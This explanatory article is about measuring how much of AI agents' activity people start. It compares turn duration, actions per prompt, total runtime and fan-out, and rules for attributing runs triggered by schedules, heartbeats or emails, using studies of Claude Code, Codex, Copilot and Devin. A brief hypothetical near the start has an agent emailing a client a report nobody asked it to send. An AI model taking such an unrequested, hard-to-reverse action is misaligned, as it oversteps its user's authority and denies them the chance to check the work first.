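# Measuring how much of an AI system's activity people start

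## What counts as a person starting an AI system's action

An AI agent is an AI system that can act as well as write. Most current agents consist of a large language model, which produces text, and ordinary software that carries out the operations the text calls for, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. Beyond that, researchers have no agreed definition. Lassiter and Bent's *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that even the leading companies define the term differently. OpenAI stresses independent work on a user's behalf, while Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stresses that the model directs its own process. People who study agents in real use mostly want something they can count, so Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it act, and counts the uses of those tools.

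Agents now work through dozens of operations after a single request, and some work with no request at all. People want to know how much of this activity humans start, partly because somebody who has just typed a request is probably still around to notice a mistake, and partly because many people in AI safety think a system that acts only when asked is safer than one that acts unasked. Companies and researchers publish figures on this, but they do not all count the same thing.

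### From a trigger to an action

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a login test fails. The software sends this prompt to the model. The model's reply calls a tool, such as the command that runs the test. The software runs the command and sends the output back, and the model's next reply calls a tool to open a file. This repeats until a reply calls no tool, which is the final answer.

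An **action**, or tool call, is an operation that the system performs on something outside itself. A call to the model is a different unit, though in coding work the two counts are similar. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) found 1.2 tool calls per model call in 43 developers' use of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) counted 775 million tool calls and 761 million model calls in a week's sample from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant.

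A **trigger** is the event that starts the system working. The developer's prompt is one kind. Anthropic's documentation for scheduled tasks in Claude Code describes several others: a scheduled time, a call from another program (such as a monitoring tool that has detected too many errors), or an event in a code repository, such as somebody proposing a change. In an office, an incoming email can also be a trigger. A **run** is the chain of all the actions that follow from one trigger. A run triggered by a person's prompt is a **turn**, which lasts until the system stops or somebody interrupts it. A **session** is a series of turns in one continuing piece of work.

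**Human input** means anything a person sends to the system: a prompt, an approval, an answer to a question, or an interruption. Only a prompt starts a turn. A developer who clicks "allow" halfway through a turn has given human input without starting a new one.

In **interactive use**, a person prompts the system and can reply to it, while non-interactive use runs from a schedule, a script or an outside event. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, all of them interactive, and describes the non-interactive use it leaves out as a substantial share of activity. Its sample can therefore show a good deal about how people steer an agent, but not how often agents work without a person present.

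The sources use the same terms differently, so they are easy to misread when compared. Zhu and colleagues use "request" to mean a turn, whereas a company that sells access to a model normally uses it to mean a single model call. Zhu and colleagues also count a model call together with its tool calls as one "step", while Liu and colleagues count each model call and each tool call as a separate step.

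### Three meanings of "who started it?"

A manager asks an agent for a report on a client's account. The agent collects the figures, writes the report and emails it to the client, although nobody had mentioned emailing anyone.

The manager set off the run, but the agent decided to send the email. Whether the manager wanted it sent depends on what the manager had planned. The manager may have planned to check the figures first, in which case the agent did something unwanted and hard to take back. Or the manager may have been about to send the report anyway, in which case the email was welcome even though the manager never decided on it. If the manager had instead set the agent to send the client a report every Friday, a clock would set off each run, but the manager would have decided to send the reports and wanted them sent.

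The three questions also need different evidence. A record of times and events is often enough to show what set off a run. Finding out who decided on the email requires reading what the manager wrote. What the manager wanted may not be written down anywhere.

Even identifying the triggering event requires a rule for how far back to look. Liu and colleagues consider only the immediate cause. In their scheme, each turn contains exactly one user-initiated model call, the one that receives the prompt, and every later call or action is agent-initiated because the output of the previous one triggered it. A nearest-trigger rule would attribute the whole turn to the person who prompted it, and a traced-origin rule would go back further and attribute the Friday reports to the manager who set up the schedule.

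The word "autonomy", which appears in most discussions of these figures, covers several of these matters at once. Anthropic uses it "somewhat informally" to mean how much an agent operates without human direction and oversight. At the low end, the agent does exactly what a person explicitly requested. At the high end, it decides both what to do and how, with little or no human involvement. But an agent can follow an explicit instruction exactly while nobody is watching, or make every decision itself while a person follows each step on a screen.

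A product can treat a scheduled instruction as an assignment but not as consent. When a scheduled task fires in Claude Code, the agent carries out the saved prompt. But according to Anthropic's documentation, that prompt is "not live user input" and can't count as a person's approval of anything during the run. Whatever the task does through the person's linked accounts still appears under that person's name, so a project's history will attribute a change to a developer even if they were asleep when the agent made it.

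### One day at a small firm

In an invented example for comparing the measures, a small firm uses one agent for its office work. Staff send it 10 prompts in one day, and each prompt leads to 12 actions. The agent must ask before certain operations, so staff also click 30 approvals during those turns.

The agent also runs an hourly check, called a heartbeat, which the office manager set up some months ago. A timer wakes the agent, which looks through the shared inbox and the calendar for anything to do. The check runs 24 times, with 5 actions each time. Finally, a customer emails to complain about an invoice. The office manager connected the agent to the complaints address long ago, so the email sets off a run without anyone at the firm doing anything. The agent takes 60 actions to look up the orders, compare the prices and prepare a correction.

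| Trigger | Runs | Actions per run | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt from staff | 10 | 12 | 120 |
| Hourly check | 24 | 5 | 120 |
| Customer's email | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Whole day | 35 | | 300 |

Although the customer is a person, their email counts here as an incoming message and not as a human input, because they were writing to the firm and may not know that an agent reads its mail. Real days are less regular than this one, with some turns ending after a single reply and others lasting for hours.

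### Logs and labelled transcripts

Researchers who want to describe such a day have two kinds of evidence. One is the log, a list of events and times that the software writes as it works. Logs vary greatly in how much they contain. Claude Code and Codex by default keep one for every session, and Zhu and colleagues found that these logs included the text of the user's messages, every tool call with its details, and every result. Liu and colleagues had only times, durations, tool names, amounts of text processed, and whether each call succeeded, with none of the text itself. A log of that sort would show that an email tool ran successfully at 2:02, but not who received the email or whether the manager had asked for it.

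Logs make it easy to link actions to prompts. According to Anthropic's documentation, each prompt in the data that a firm can export from Claude Code gets an identifier, which all later events carry until the next prompt arrives. For Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, Anthropic says the data also show whether the user approved each action, the user rejected it, or it went ahead automatically under existing permissions. An analyst can therefore distinguish actions that a user approved at the time from those allowed by an earlier permission.

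The label "user" does not always mean that a person sent the message. Claude Code records a "user prompt" event when a person submits a prompt, but Anthropic notes that it also records one on turns the software starts on its own. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, the manual page for a timer in the company's agent Hermes, states that the timer's instruction enters the conversation as an ordinary user message. If the small firm's hourly check worked that way, a count of the day's user messages would be 34, although the staff sent only 10 of them and the timer sent the other 24.

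Zhu and colleagues' method can also undercount the model calls that people start. If a person sends a message while the agent is still working, the coding agents in the TraceLab data deliver it together with the next tool result, and the method counts the following model call as started by the tool. The effect on the totals is probably small, since sessions averaged 9.2 requests and 8.9 user-initiated model calls. But the uncounted messages are mid-course corrections, which are some of the clearest cases of a person steering the agent.

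The other kind of evidence is the transcript, the full text of prompts, replies, tool calls and results, which a language model reads and labels. These labels can cover decisions as well as events. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic used Claude to score nearly a million tool calls, read in context, from 1 to 10 for autonomy. The researchers set no fixed criteria for the levels and relied on Claude's general judgement, so they say the scores are useful for comparing actions but mean little individually. Claude also labelled whether a person was involved in each call. When the researchers checked a portion by hand, the calls labelled as having nobody involved were nearly always labelled correctly, but some calls were labelled as involving a person when none was involved, so the published figures for human involvement are upper bounds. One reason for this error is that a transcript can contain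 a person's words without that person steering anything, as with the customer's complaint about the invoice.

Logs can be used to check some of the labels. In the June study, Anthropic compared a model's description of each session with automatic records, and more than 90% of the sessions that the model had labelled as creating or modifying code did show changes to code. This supports the model's labels for the kind of work done, but there is no similar record of who decided on the work. Anthropic also acknowledges that many sessions may be too long and complex for human readers to supply a correct answer to compare against.

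### Why separate requests are hard to join

Both kinds of evidence are far more useful when an analyst can see a whole session, which the company that supplies the model often can't. Many of its customers build their own agents and reach the model through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. Anthropic's API is stateless by default, so it keeps no memory of a conversation between calls, and the customer's software resends the full history each time. If the small firm had built its agent on this API, a turn of 12 actions, taken one at a time, would reach Anthropic as 13 separate requests, each longer than the one before.

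Matching API requests by the text they share should work for a simple conversation, but it is less reliable for long-running agents. When a history grows too long, the software replaces it with a summary, a step known as compaction. Liu and colleagues found compaction in 7.8% of Copilot sessions, but those sessions accounted for 44% of all the text processed, and compaction typically removed more than 70% of the text the model had been receiving. Agents that hand parts of a job to other agents create further histories with different beginnings. Thousands of unrelated conversations may also open with the same standing instructions from the same customer. Anthropic reports that it has no reliable way to group independent API requests into sessions. It lists finding one that also protects privacy as a problem for the whole industry to work on.

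Joining the requests would still not show what started the run, because a prompt that an employee types can reach the supplier in exactly the same form as one that a timer pulls from a file. The supplier also cannot see whether anyone at the customer's office reviews the agent's work before it goes out.

Anthropic therefore sampled single tool calls from its API traffic and studied each by itself. This covers thousands of customers, but it gives long runs more weight. In a random draw from the small firm's 300 actions, the one run about the invoice would appear as often as five of the staff's turns combined.

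The difficulty mostly disappears when the supplier also runs the software around the model. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from beginning to end, and its *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a hosting service for customers' agents in which the session is one of the basic units. Some of the missing link to the trigger can also be recovered. A program that launches Claude Code without a person present can pass along its own identifier, and the agent's actions then appear under that program in the log, according to Anthropic's documentation.

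## The time and number of steps between human inputs

An analyst who can see a whole session can measure how much the agent does between human inputs. Researchers use three figures for this. **Turn duration** is the time from when an agent starts work on a prompt to when it stops. **Actions per prompt** is the number of actions divided by the number of prompts from people. **Total agent runtime** is the combined working time of all the agents one person runs, usually over a day.

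All three serve as rough measures of autonomy. They are also easy to misread, partly for reasons that roboticists had already found by 2004.

### Neglect time and fan-out

A robot that needs constant steering doesn't save its user any time, so Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed measuring a robot's autonomy by its **neglect time**, which is how long a person can ignore it before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Their example is a simple robot that drives in the direction the user sets until it meets a tree or a rock. Its neglect time is roughly the time it takes to reach the obstacle.

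The other quantity they needed was interaction effort, roughly the time a person spends giving the robot its next instructions. With NT for neglect time and IE for interaction effort, one robot takes up this share of the person's time:

IE / (IE + NT)

Turning the fraction upside down gives the **fan-out**, the number of robots that one person can operate at once:

fan-out = (IE + NT) / IE

If a robot needs one minute of instruction and then drives by itself for four, it takes up a fifth of a person's time, so one person can run five such robots.

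If somebody halves the robot's speed, it needs eight minutes to reach the same tree. The neglect time doubles and the fan-out rises from five to nine, although the robot can't do anything new. Olsen and Goodrich saw this problem and wanted people to read neglect time together with a measure of how well the robot does its task. They also pointed out that a robot may run by itself for a long time only because its designers spent far longer programming it, and they counted that programming as interaction.

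Neglect time was hard to measure. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood first tried to measure it by putting a robot at a random spot with a random goal and timing it until it arrived or got stuck. Videotapes of people using the robots showed that these times were consistently too long. Users redirected the robot early when they saw a dead end coming, and they often gave it short-term goals because they did not trust it to solve small problems on its own.

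Olsen and Wood switched to activity time, which runs from a user's command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Turn duration is a similar measure for a coding agent. But they warned that activity and neglect differ, since a robot can be active while its user watches every move.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) splits neglect time into how long the robot can manage by itself and how long the person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the person's estimate becomes less accurate. In the study's test, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out. The same issue affects data on coding agents, because people may stop an agent long before it would have failed.

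### How long a turn lasts

For its February 2026 study, Anthropic timed each turn in interactive Claude Code sessions from when Claude started working to when it finished, asked a question, or was interrupted by the user. Approvals do not end a turn, so a ten-minute turn may include several approvals.

The median turn length was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. But the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

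One turn in a thousand can take up a noticeable share of an AI system's working time without changing the median turn length. Suppose that 999 turns last 45 seconds each and one lasts 45 minutes. The long turn makes up about 5.7% of the total working time. If it lasted 25 minutes, it would make up about 3.2%, but the median would still be 45 seconds. Real turns vary much more than this, so the long ones matter more. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, the median turn took 38 seconds and the mean was 4.3 minutes.

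Anthropic argues that better models can't fully explain the increase, because it was smooth, and better models alone should have produced a jump at each release. It suggests that experienced users came to trust the tool, gave it more ambitious tasks, and benefited from improvements to the product. This is plausible, though users may also take weeks to discover what a new model can do, which would smooth out a jump.

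The 99.9th percentile declined somewhat from mid-January, and Anthropic offers two guesses about why. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, which may have changed the mix of sessions. People returning from the holidays may also have moved from hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

Later data are broadly similar to Anthropic's for the typical turn but not for the long ones. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied open-source developers who had agreed to have their sessions recorded in public. In the September 2026 version of the data, the median Claude Code turn was shorter than Anthropic's, and the 99.9th percentile was longer.

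| Source | Turns covered | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Interactive Claude Code, late 2025 to early 2026 | 45 seconds | | | under 25 minutes, rising to over 45 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 43 developers, Claude Code and Codex | 38 seconds | 6.4 minutes | 43.9 minutes | |
| Baumann and colleagues | Open-source developers, Claude Code | about 20 seconds | under 90 seconds | | 55 minutes |

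The longest 1% of turns in Zhu and colleagues' logs lasted about as long as the longest 0.1% in Anthropic's data. The most likely reason is that Zhu and colleagues' logs come from researchers building and testing computer systems, which involves commands that take a long time to run.

Those commands can account for most of a long turn. Across all the logs, running tools took about 60% of response time. Calls longer than a minute made up 4% of tool calls but 85% of tool time. In a typical turn, however, the tools finished in a fraction of a second and the model spent nearly all the time producing text. A 40-minute turn may therefore contain hundreds of small decisions, or one command that starts a 38-minute test.

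The measured time can even include time the agent spends waiting for a person. Claude Code has a tool for asking the user a question, and Zhu and colleagues list it among the tool calls that can take minutes to finish. They appear to count the wait for an answer as part of the turn, whereas Anthropic's study treats a question as the end of the turn.

Turn duration also differs from the time between one prompt and the next, which includes the time the user spends reading, thinking, or doing something else. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, the average session stayed open for 8.2 hours, and waiting for the user took up 92% of total session time. When the researchers capped each wait at an hour, the share was still 64%.

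### When the number moves and delegation does not

Anthropic calls turn duration an "imperfect proxy for autonomy" because several factors raise or lower it at once, and the company can measure only their combined effect. These factors can change turn duration even when people hand over the same work on the same terms.

A faster model can shorten a turn without changing what happens in it. Anthropic sells a fast mode that generates output 2.5 times as fast as usual. In the average turn that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the model spent 1.7 of the 4.3 minutes generating text. If it had generated that text 2.5 times as fast and the tools had taken as long as before, the turn would have lasted about 3.3 minutes. A chart that used turn duration to measure autonomy would show a fall of almost a quarter, even if the prompt, the actions and the result were identical.

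Subagents, which are additional agents that the main agent launches to handle parts of a job, have a similar effect. Baumann and colleagues found at least one in 48% of Claude Code sessions. If a developer asks for a review of three parts of a program and each takes 20 minutes, a single agent needs an hour to review them one after another, while three subagents working at the same time need 20 minutes. The turn is then a third as long, although the agents do the same amount of work without the developer.

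Counting actions does not fully solve this. If each of three subagents takes 30 actions, a full count gives 90, but counting only the main agent's tool calls could give as few as three.

New users can change an average even if existing users behave as they did before. According to Anthropic's June 2026 study of Claude Code, a prompt sets off about 12 actions in a typical session with an expert and about five in one with a novice. If a product had only experts and then gained enough novices to send half the prompts, its average would drop from 12 to 8.5. New users can also lower the share of very long turns. If two turns in every thousand last over 45 minutes, and newcomers then double the number of turns without adding any long ones, the rate falls to one in a thousand. A similar change in the mix of users may explain the dip in early 2026.

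More ambitious tasks make turns longer, and in this case delegation has changed. A steady median turn duration could therefore mean that nothing happened, or that people gave bigger tasks to faster models. Distinguishing between these would require data on the same users doing comparable tasks over time, with model speed held constant.

### The comparison with METR's time horizon

Turn duration often appears beside a better-known number from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR estimates the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a person. When Anthropic published its February study, METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile of turn duration in Claude Code was about 42 minutes.

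METR measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person, while a log of turns measures how long the agent runs, so comparing the two doesn't show that people were using a small fraction of what the model could do. Suppose a job takes a skilled programmer five hours and an agent 20 minutes. METR would treat it as a five-hour task, but the logged turn would be 20 minutes long. If the next model finished the job in ten minutes, the turn would halve in length and the task would still be a five-hour task. A faster model could therefore widen the apparent gap between ability and use, even if people delegated just as much.

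METR also tests models in an idealised setting, with no human interaction and no real consequences, whereas in Claude Code the model stops to ask for feedback and users interrupt it.

Anthropic explains all this, and says in a footnote that it does not attempt to reason across the two measures. But in the main text it still concludes that together they suggest people give models less latitude than the models can handle, which it calls a "deployment overhang". The comparison is weak support for that conclusion, and Anthropic's other evidence is somewhat better. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the models were also improving over those months, so the change doesn't show how much spare ability they had at the start.

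Baumann and colleagues make a similar comparison, setting their 55-minute figure against a later METR estimate of 12 hours. It has the same problem.

A better comparison for METR's figure would be an estimate of how long the tasks people actually hand over would take a person. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) estimated this for Codex. They had a language model read a sample of requests from users with personal accounts and estimate how long each would take an experienced person without AI. The share of these users who sent at least one request estimated to take an hour or more rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% by May 2026. For requests of eight hours or more, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

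This result is very different from the median turn, which barely changes. But the percentages describe each user's hardest request of the month, so someone who sends more requests has more chances to cross the threshold. They also reflect what users asked for, while METR's figure concerns what a model completes. OpenAI's summary of the research, *How agents are transforming work* (2026), says readers should treat the thresholds as directional rather than exact.

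### Actions per prompt

Counting actions avoids the effect of model speed on elapsed time, since a faster model needs no fewer tool calls to edit the same ten files. In Anthropic's June 2026 study, covering October 2025 to April 2026, each prompt led to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. A typical session had about four turns.

Other data give similar averages. Zhu and colleagues found a mean of 10.8 tool calls per prompt, and Baumann and colleagues' totals work out to about nine. But these averages don't describe a typical prompt. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, the median was two tool calls. At least a quarter of prompts led to none, a tenth led to 30 or more, and one in a hundred led to 113 or more.

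The average also depends on which actions and inputs it includes. In the earlier example of an invented firm's day, staff sent 10 prompts and clicked 30 approvals, and 120 of the agent's 300 actions came from prompted runs.

| What the analyst counts | Calculation | Actions per input |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted runs only | 120 / 10 | 12 |
| All actions, per prompt | 300 / 10 | 30 |
| All actions, with approvals as inputs | 300 / 40 | 7.5 |

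All three figures correctly describe the same day. The first measures how much work a prompt sets off. The second is high because it divides machine-triggered work by prompts that did not start it. The third is low because it counts a click on "allow" the same as a written instruction. Mistaking the timer's 24 messages for prompts would give 300 / 34, or about 8.8.

Anthropic's figure is of the first kind because its study covers only interactive sessions. A company could make its agents look closely supervised by counting approvals as human inputs, or independent by counting everything the agents did and dividing by prompts alone. Such a figure is hard to interpret unless the publisher gives both the numerator and the denominator.

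In the June study, a prompt set off about five actions and 600 words of output in typical novice sessions, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in typical expert sessions. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale, based on how precisely the user framed directions, what the user asked Claude to check, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the reverse. The rating was specific to the task, so a senior engineer new to a programming language could count as a beginner.

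Much of this gap seems to come from other differences between the sessions. When Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, the value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the scale was associated with about 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, 9% a step compounds to about 41% more actions, compared with 140% more (12 versus five) without the controls.

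The rating and the count also come from the same transcript, which might inflate the connection between them, because people have more chances to show what they know in a long, detailed session.

Even the smaller difference is a reason not to assume that a high count means a lack of human direction. An expert might tell the agent which rules an accounting script must enforce, which files matter and how to test the result. The agent can then take many steps before it needs more input. A novice might ask it to "fix the spreadsheet" and get a short reply with a follow-up question. The expert's agent does more between inputs, but the expert has also specified more of what it does.

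People can also supply direction before a session starts. *Codified Context* (2026) describes one software project over 70 days and 283 sessions, in which 2,801 human prompts led to 16,522 autonomous agent turns, or about six per prompt. These turns include tool calls, reviews of plans and consultations between agents, so they aren't directly comparable to the actions in the other studies. The project's developer had written a large body of standing instructions and background for the agents to load. More than 80% of the prompts were 100 words or fewer, which is consistent with the developer having less to explain because of this material. A count of prompts doesn't include the work of preparing it.

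### Total runtime and parallel agents

A person waiting for one agent can start another, so Johnston and colleagues add up the duration of all the turns each Codex user starts in a day. They exclude non-interactive turns, such as those run by a script. On June 11, 2026, the median OpenAI employee using Codex had 2.5 hours of turns. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently been averaging about 71 hours a day, a rise of nearly 88% since April 7.

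The daily total can reach 71 hours because the researchers add overlapping turns together, so three agents running all day would total 72 hours. According to the company's summary, the 99th percentile is more than 60 hours, and users spread these turns over several agents at once.

Summing like this is a reasonable way to measure how much work the agents do, but it is a poor measure of how long any of them goes without human input. If a person starts three agents together and leaves them alone for two hours, the total is six agent-hours, and the gap between inputs is two hours. If the person instead starts the three agents 40 minutes apart and gives each a new task every two hours, each agent still goes two hours without input, but the person sends a prompt every 40 minutes. Olsen and Wood's version of fan-out, which divides activity time by interaction time, fits the second arrangement.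 With two hours of activity for every 40 minutes of a person's attention, the fan-out is three.

The median employee's 2.5 hours are just as ambiguous. They could be a single long run or 200 turns of 45 seconds each, with someone reading each reply and typing the next prompt.

Johnston and colleagues use the gaps between an agent's responses to decide when it is working. They count gaps of up to 30 minutes, since the agent may be waiting for a tool to finish, and exclude longer ones, because these often mean that it is paused or waiting for the user. Some limit is necessary, but it has odd effects on gaps close to 30 minutes. Waiting for a 25-minute test adds 25 minutes to the day's total, while waiting for a 35-minute test adds nothing. If a user takes 25 minutes to notice a question, that time could presumably count too.

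The researchers count all of a turn's time toward the day it began, so if a 30-hour turn started on Monday morning, Monday's total would be 30 hours even if the user ran nothing else.

A more direct measure of parallel work is the largest number of turns a user had running at the same time during a week. It includes only turns in different conversations that overlapped for at least 30 seconds. About two-thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI never had two turns running at once (67.4% of those with organisational accounts and 63.9% of those with personal ones). Inside OpenAI, only 10.7% never did, and 28.6% had five or more agents running at some point.

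OpenAI's staff know the models well and have no limits on how much they can use them. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that the company is not representative of organisations today, but they present it as an example of what use may look like elsewhere once lack of familiarity and usage limits are no longer obstacles.

Running five agents at once also differs slightly from having a fan-out of five. The roboticists counted only robots that were making acceptable progress, whereas Johnston and colleagues count all overlapping turns, including any in which the agent is continuing with a mistake that its user hasn't noticed yet. Anyone interested in oversight would want to look at those turns first.

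### Limits that developers set in advance

Coding agents mostly stop when they finish or when their users stop them, but developers of other agents often decide beforehand how much the agent may do before a person intervenes. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who build agents and focused on 86 systems already in use or on trial, many of them in finance, technology and corporate services. Sixty respondents answered a question about how many steps their agent takes before a person has to intervene. Of these, 68% reported at most ten steps, and 47% reported fewer than five.

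The researchers also interviewed 20 teams and found that these limits were often deliberate. Teams worried about reliability, and sometimes the problem was too complex or the model's plans too unpredictable for a longer run. In 16 of the 20 cases, the developers had laid out the sequence of tasks themselves. For example, one agent for insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. It has some freedom in how it does each task but can't choose which tasks to do. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, in an isolated test environment.

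These numbers come from developers' survey answers, whereas the coding figures come from logs. The survey numbers describe a system's design more than its behaviour on a given day. If a step meant the same as an action, a limit of ten steps would not affect the median turn in Zhu and colleagues' logs, which had two actions, but it would cut short at least one turn in ten. The survey ran from July to October 2025, which is old for this field, and Pan and colleagues caution against treating its percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

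In these workplaces, a low number of steps is something developers chose in order to keep control. Other people treat a high number as the goal. Rajah, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligence Impact Quotient (IIQ)*, propose a score for how deeply AI has become part of a person's work. One of the factors in it is autonomy:

autonomy factor = 1 + γ ln(1 + U)

Here U is a weighted sum of the steps that agents take without user intervention and the hours they are actively running, and γ is a constant that sets how much autonomy matters. The formula discounts repeated tasks and leaves out idle time, so a user can't raise the score much by rerunning the same job or leaving an agent open overnight. The logarithm also keeps a very long run from dominating the score. But if two agents finish the same job in the same number of steps, the slower one still scores higher. And if an employee stops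 an agent halfway to correct a mistake, the score falls because the agent takes fewer steps on its own.

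## The share of actions started by people and by machines

Turn duration and actions per prompt describe work that begins with a prompt. Agents also work when a timer goes off or an email arrives. An analyst who wants to cover all of this can calculate the share of activity that people start:

human-started share = units that people started / all units

The analyst can count actions, runs, sessions or calls to the model, and needs a rule for deciding who started each one. Depending on these two choices, the share started by people in the same log can be 100% or close to zero.

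### Units and rules of attribution

In the earlier example of a small firm's day, the agent took 120 actions after 10 staff prompts, 120 after 24 hourly heartbeats and 60 after a customer's email.

| Unit | What counts as started by a person | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Everything in a run that a staff prompt set off (nearest-trigger rule) | 120 / 300 | 40% |
| Runs | Every run that a staff prompt set off | 10 / 35 | 29% |
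| Actions | Prompted runs, plus runs on a schedule that a person set up (traced-origin rule) | 240 / 300 | 80% |
| Actions | All of those, plus the run that the customer's email set off | 300 / 300 | 100% |
| Actions | Only the first action after each prompt | 10 / 300 | 3% |

People start a smaller share of the runs than of the actions because the heartbeat starts many short runs. Some runs contain no actions. Johnston and colleagues found that about 40% of Codex turns in one week of June 2026 used no external tool. Someone who mostly asks the agent questions therefore raises the share of runs that people start but hardly affects the share of actions.

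The 3% comes from a strict reading of "started", in which the prompt causes only the first action and each action causes the next. Liu and colleagues' scheme for GitHub Copilot similarly credits the user with one model call per turn. This reading suits an engineer who needs to know what came immediately before each call. It adds little as a measure of human involvement, because for prompted work the share is just one divided by the number of actions per prompt. If staff had prompted every run that day and each run had 12 actions, the share would be about 8%, however closely they were watching.

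The traced-origin rule has the opposite weakness. The customer's email set off 60 actions, and the rule can reach 100% by counting either the customer or the office manager, who connected the agent to the complaints address, as the person who started them. But somebody installed and connected every agent, so a rule that traces actions back to the agent's setup gives 100% at every firm on every day.

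The rule needs a cutoff to be informative, and the 80% figure comes from setting that cutoff at schedules. One possible defence is that a manager who sets a timer knows when the agent will run and what instruction it will get, whereas nobody knows what will arrive in a mailbox. The hourly check weakens this defence, because what the agent does each hour also depends on what is in the inbox.

Commercial products already use both rules. According to Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane*, the documentation for an agent platform, each scheduled run acts on behalf of the person who created the trigger, and transcripts and cost reports attribute the run to that person. According to x1agent's *Sessions and the scheduler*, another agent platform's log marks each session as started by "user" or "scheduler" and leaves the user's identity blank for scheduled sessions. If the small firm's prompts and hourly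 checks ran on both platforms, Redpanda's records would name a person for all 34 runs and x1agent's for only 10.

Redpanda's rule helps a firm decide who should answer for a run or pay for it, while x1agent's gives a better idea of whether anyone was at a keyboard when the run began. Both rules produce odd cases. At Redpanda, editing a schedule doesn't change who it runs as, so if a colleague completely rewrote the instruction, the runs would still appear under the name of the person who created the schedule. x1agent counts a session as started by a user if someone clicks a button or a request comes in through the API, so a monitoring program that calls the API at 3 a.m. would presumably count as a user too.

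Agents can also set up the triggers themselves. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, says that a user can run a task once and then tell Devin to keep doing it, and Devin will schedule its own recurring sessions. An analyst who looks only at who created the schedule would call the later sessions machine-started, while one who reads the conversation would trace them to the user's request.

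Devin can also divide a large task among several other Devins, each on its own virtual machine. If one prompt leads to ten more Devins and the log counts each as a session, the person started only one of the 11 sessions. The nearest-trigger rule, applied to sessions, gives 9% as the share started by people, although all the work came from a single request.

### How heartbeats change the share

A heartbeat leaves the agent to work out whether anything needs doing, whereas a scheduled task gives it a fixed job. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes heartbeats in OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that runs continuously on its user's machine. By default, a scheduler triggers the agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. Both the user and software the user installs can add to this file.

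The human-started share depends heavily on how often the timer fires. If the small firm's office manager changed the check from hourly to half-hourly, the agent would wake 48 times a day and take 240 actions on these checks instead of 120. The day's total would rise to 420, and the share prompted by staff would fall from 40% to 29%. Staff would still send the same 10 prompts, and the agent might not get any more done, since it would find the same emails in smaller batches.

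Most of a heartbeat's actions may also be checks that find nothing. Suppose only four of the 24 hourly checks find something to do. If the analyst leaves out the 20 empty ones, the day has 200 actions, and people started 60% of them. The analyst might reasonably leave them out, because opening an empty inbox hardly counts as initiative. But someone worried about what an agent does unattended might want to know that it had access to the inbox 24 times.

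The heartbeat's instructions can come from people with no connection to the firm. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. An OpenClaw user joins by installing a set of instructions, which the agent follows by adding an entry to its heartbeat checklist. Every 30 minutes after that, the agent fetches a file from Moltbook's server and follows the steps in it, which may include reading the feed, commenting on a post or writing a new one.

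This arrangement gives the people who run Moltbook a good deal of influence over what the agents do. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the instruction files to identify six changes over 40 days. When Moltbook redesigned the heartbeat file in March, the number of posts per day halved. General encouragement to upvote good posts had no visible effect until upvoting became an explicit step in the checklist.

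When this produces a post, the nearest trigger is a timer, and the traced origin is the owner who installed the instructions. Neither rule attributes the post to Moltbook's staff, even though they could halve the activity of thousands of agents by changing their file, without any action by the agents' owners.

### What published figures leave out

Anthropic's June 2026 study leaves out non-interactive use, so by the nearest-trigger rule, people started 100% of the actions in it. The Codex runtimes also exclude non-interactive use. Anthropic doesn't say what percentage of activity this use makes up, though it says developing a way to measure such use is a priority. Its February study sampled API traffic, which includes some non-interactive use, but Anthropic didn't know what had started each run.

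A study limited to prompted sessions can't detect a move away from prompting. If the small firm put all 10 of its daily prompts on a schedule, its work would drop out of the sample, and the averages for everyone else would stay the same. The remaining sessions might even look more hands-on, since people probably automate routine jobs first, and those needed the least steering.

People start 70% of Devin sessions at Cognition, according to nader in *Engineering for Agents That Never Sleep*. They do so in the web app or through the workplace messaging tool Slack or the project management tool Linear. The other 30% start automatically through the API, schedules and other automations. nader expects the proportions to reverse within a few months, and people to start 10% of sessions within a year.

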